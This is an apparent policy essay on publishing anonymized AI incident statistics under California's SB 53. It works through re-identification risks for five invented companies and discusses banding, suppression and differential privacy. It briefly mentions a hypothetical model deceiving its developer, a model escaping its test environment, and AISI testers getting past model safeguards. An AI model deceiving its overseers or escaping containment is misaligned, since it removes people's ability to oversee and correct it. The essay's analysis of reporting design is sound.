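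Suppose the list has five names, all invented: Halden, Larkmoor, Pellan, Tessary and Wexcombe. In January 2028 Cal OES releases this table for 2027. Both breakdowns come from questions on its incident form.

| | Used inside the company | Used by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causing injury | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deception of the developer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Newspapers have already reported that a Larkmoor agent injured a worker in a customer's warehouse. That must be the one customer incident, so the reader subtracts it and is left with two incidents, both inside companies. In one, a model hurt somebody, and in the other, a model deceived its own developer.

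The reader can then rule out companies. The last column is based on the assumption that each of the two incidents is equally likely to have happened at any company not ruled out.

| What the reader learns | Companies left | Chance that Halden had at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5 | 36% |
| Wexcombe trained its first frontier model after the year ended | 4 | 44% |
| Pellan tells investors that it has never had a reportable incident | 3 | 56% |
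| Larkmoor says the warehouse accident was its only one | 2 | 75% |

If Cal OES had added the harmless-looking line "three companies reported incidents", the last figure would be 100%.

No rule on statistics can prevent the last two steps, because companies remain free to talk about themselves. A company with a clean record has a strong incentive to say so, and each denial makes the companies that stay silent look more suspicious. Halden could issue a false denial, but SB 53 penalizes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

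Competitors can infer more from the statistics than the public can. Tessary knows that the deception case was its own, so if the other companies' denials are true, it can conclude that the in-house injury happened at Halden. Tessary could pass this on to an insurer or a rival salesperson.

Losing anonymity could hurt an employee more than it would hurt Halden. The company would lose some reputation, which SB 53 does not tell officials to protect, although the word "anonymized" presumably protects its name. An employee who warned the attorney general could lose her career. Suppose his summary shows one employee report, and Halden has just received a letter from his office asking about its containment tests. Halden would then know that someone on its fifteen-person safety team wrote to him. The attorney general might reasonably leave out even the number of reports.

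### What the statistician's tools would do

The US agency that runs Medicare, the health program for older people, does not publish any count from 1 to 10 patients. Applying that rule to the Cal OES table would remove every number except the zero. Withholding only counts of 1 and 2 would leave just the zero and the grand total.

If Cal OES hides only the count of in-house deception cases, a reader can recover it by subtracting the zero beside it from the row total of one. Cal OES would therefore have to hide the other number in that row too. A reader could then recover each of those two numbers from its column total, so Cal OES would have to hide all four inner cells.

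Even that does not hide the numbers here. Only two sets of whole numbers fit the remaining totals, the real one and one in which both injuries happened in-house and the deception happened at a customer's site. The newspaper story about Larkmoor rules out the second set, so the reader can work out all four hidden numbers.

**Dominance rules** protect totals to which one company contributes most. Suppose the state published only the industry's total of 1,000 failed containment tests, of which 800 were at Halden, 150 at Larkmoor and 50 at the other three companies together. Larkmoor could subtract its own 150 and learn that Halden had at most 850, which is about 6% too high. A statistical office might withhold a total if, for example, one company contributes more than 75% of it, or if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure to within 10%. This total breaks both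 rules. Many other totals for frontier AI would too, because the industry has so few companies and they differ so much in size.

Cal OES could report counts in bands, such as "1 to 4" instead of "3". Readers could no longer work out exact numbers by subtraction, but a year with one incident would look the same as a year with four.

Before publishing, Cal OES could add a random whole number to the true count. For example, the number could be 0 with probability 1/3, 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, 2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step. Any published figure would then be at most twice as likely with Halden's incident in the data as without it. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the count included Halden's incident could become at most two-thirds sure of it. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee differential privacy, and the Census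 Bureau used a version of it for the 2020 census.

The same noise would make a count of three unreliable. The published figure would be right one time in three, and one time in six it would be zero or lower, or six or higher. Cal OES would be only twice as likely to publish a 2 in a year with three incidents as in a year with none.

Reducing the noise would make the count more accurate but reveal more about Halden. If each further step from the true count were a tenth as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely, the published count would be right about 82% of the time, but a reader could go from even odds on Halden to 91%. Hiding one incident takes noise about as large as one incident, which is a third of the total here. If there were 300 incidents, the original noise would rarely shift the count by more than 1%.

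### Secret letters, lost germs and unnamed models

The FBI uses national security letters to get customer records from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval, usually with an order not to tell anyone. Since 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act has let companies publish how many secret demands they receive, but only in bands. A company can report the letters separately in bands of 500, starting with "0 to 499". It can use bands as narrow as 100 if it combines all its national security demands and reports once a year.

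In 2014 Twitter showed the FBI a draft report it wanted to publish, which gave exact numbers of the government demands it received in the second half of 2013 and named the kinds it had never received. The FBI objected and Twitter sued. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit read classified evidence and ruled for the government, accepting that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

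The US government publishes an exact national total of national security letters, which was 19,212 in 2013. Nobody can work out a single company's figure from that total, so it can be exact while each company's own figure stays in a band. The same approach wouldn't work for AI incidents, because the total for the whole industry may be only three, and publishing it could reveal individual companies' figures. A wide band would also hide more of what readers want to know. Whether a company with hundreds of millions of users received no letters or 400 hardly changes what most people would think of it, but whether it had no AI incidents or four is most of what they want to know.

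Reporting on dangerous pathogens is a better comparison. American laboratories that hold pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola must report every theft, loss or release to the Federal Select Agent Program. Federal law keeps most details about individual laboratories out of public records, but the program publishes yearly totals. Roughly 250 registered organizations typically report around 200 releases and a few losses a year, and almost never a theft.

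The totals are large because a "release" can be as small as a spill that exposes one worker. The low threshold makes the figures safer to publish and more informative. Laboratories filed more than 700 reports from 2004 to 2010, and those included 11 infections, none fatal. That suggests most reported accidents made no one ill, which a count of infections alone would not show.

The same figures show how a trend can mislead. Laboratories filed fewer than 20 reports in 2004 and well over 200 in 2010. The increase is much more likely to have come from laboratories learning what they were supposed to report than from a tenfold rise in carelessness.

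Totals also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. In 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade, and nearly 200 laboratories had received some. Earlier totals could not have included those shipments. In July, OpenAI similarly learned from Hugging Face what its own agents had done.

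*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks for lessons in nine safety-critical industries, and its topics include near misses and voluntary reporting channels alongside mandatory ones. If California collected reports of near misses, such as a model that got out of its test environment but did no damage, it could count events similar to laboratory spills.

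The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pools tests of more than 30 models since late 2023 without naming them. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 9% to about 50%. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

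Pooling works fairly well here because the institute has many results for each model, and because a trend in the best score doesn't depend on whose score it is. But release dates are public and few companies release models at the frontier, so a reader could look for pairs of models released six months apart and guess which ones the figures describe. Policymakers can see from the figures that safeguards can improve quickly, but a hospital choosing an AI product can't tell from them whether it is buying the ten-minute model or the seven-hour one.

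### What a count of incidents can support

A state's count of incidents depends on how many happen, whether developers notice them and decide that they qualify, whether somebody files a report, and whether an official reviews it. Suppose ten qualifying incidents happen every year, and developers notice three one year and six the next because they have improved their monitoring. The count doubles although the models are no more dangerous.

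Chance also affects counts this small. If the true rate stayed at three incidents a year, about one year in twelve would still have six or more, and one in twenty would have none. Finding a trend would take several years of stable reporting rules.

The rules that determine the count may change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the Legislature agrees to the request, the count will probably jump in the first year of the wider definition, even if the models behave no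 differently. Cal OES could prevent confusion by publishing that year's number under both definitions.

Adding the states' counts together can also overstate the number of incidents, because a company might report the same serious incident to California, New York and Illinois. Differences between the counts can help identify a company. If California counted three incidents and New York two over the same months, a reader would look for a company that one law covers and the other doesn't. The states would have to agree on what to suppress, or one state's figures could reveal what another had withheld.

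Within those limits, even crude counts of how many SB 53 filings were due and how many arrived would show whether any company was complying, which the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee couldn't tell in August. Figures on deadlines and on how many public reports officials read would show whether anyone uses the system. The number of reviewed events that fell short of the threshold would show whether the definition is too narrow. That number would be especially useful now because lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" set of new AI bills at an October hearing on SB 53's results, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

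Aggregate statistics cannot show that a particular company is safe. Naming companies would be of limited help, because a company with no reports may have careful engineers or may not be looking for problems. A fair comparison would require knowing how much each company runs its models and how closely it monitors them.

### A minimal table, tried on the invented companies

Cal OES could drop the breakdowns by type and place, report this year's incidents in a band, and spend the rest of the table on how the system is working. For the invented year it might look like this:

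| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Large developers known to the office | 5 |
| Internal-use summaries due, and received | 16 due, 15 received |
| Incident reports from the public, and how many officials read | 61 received, 40 read |
| Reviewed reports that fell below the threshold | About 40 |
| Critical safety incidents confirmed this year | 1 to 4 |
| Exact total for each completed three-year period | First figure in January 2029 |
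| Did officials leave out any incident on legal grounds? | No |

SB 53 neither requires nor forbids the lines on summaries and unread reports, and the office's own tallies contain nothing a competitor or an attacker could use. The office would round the fourth line to the nearest ten, because an exact figure could help a reader work out the number of confirmed incidents. The three-year periods must not overlap, because the difference between totals for 2026–2028 and 2027–2029 would show how 2029 compared with 2026.

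If the same reader subtracts the Larkmoor accident from the band, between zero and three other incidents remain. If the reader thinks each total in the band is equally likely, the chance that Halden had at least one, even after all the denials, falls from 75% to about 53%. Tessary would go from being certain about Halden to being about two-thirds sure. Nobody outside the companies and the state could tell what kind of incident Halden might have had.

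The band "1 to 4" at least distinguishes years with incidents from years without, which a band of "0 to 4" would not. Cal OES could publish an exact zero, since there would be no incident to keep confidential. The attorney general could use the same approach for employee reports, with a first band of 1 to 9.

The three-year total protects confidentiality only if there are enough incidents. Ten or twelve across five companies would be hard to trace to any one company, and Cal OES could perhaps break them down by type. If the total after three years were still three, publishing the exact figure would expose Halden almost as badly as before, so the office would need a rule set in advance to wait another year or two.

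The table does not show the most alarming fact of the invented year, that models running inside two companies had injured someone and deceived their developer. Cal OES could send the underlying reports to the Legislature, but voters would see only "1 to 4". For nuclear accidents, Congress chose a yearly report that describes individual events, and that report exposed the Tennessee uranium spill to the plant's neighbors. California could let Cal OES add a short description of each AI incident once any flaw had a fix, but the Legislature would first have to change the requirement that the information be anonymized and aggregated.
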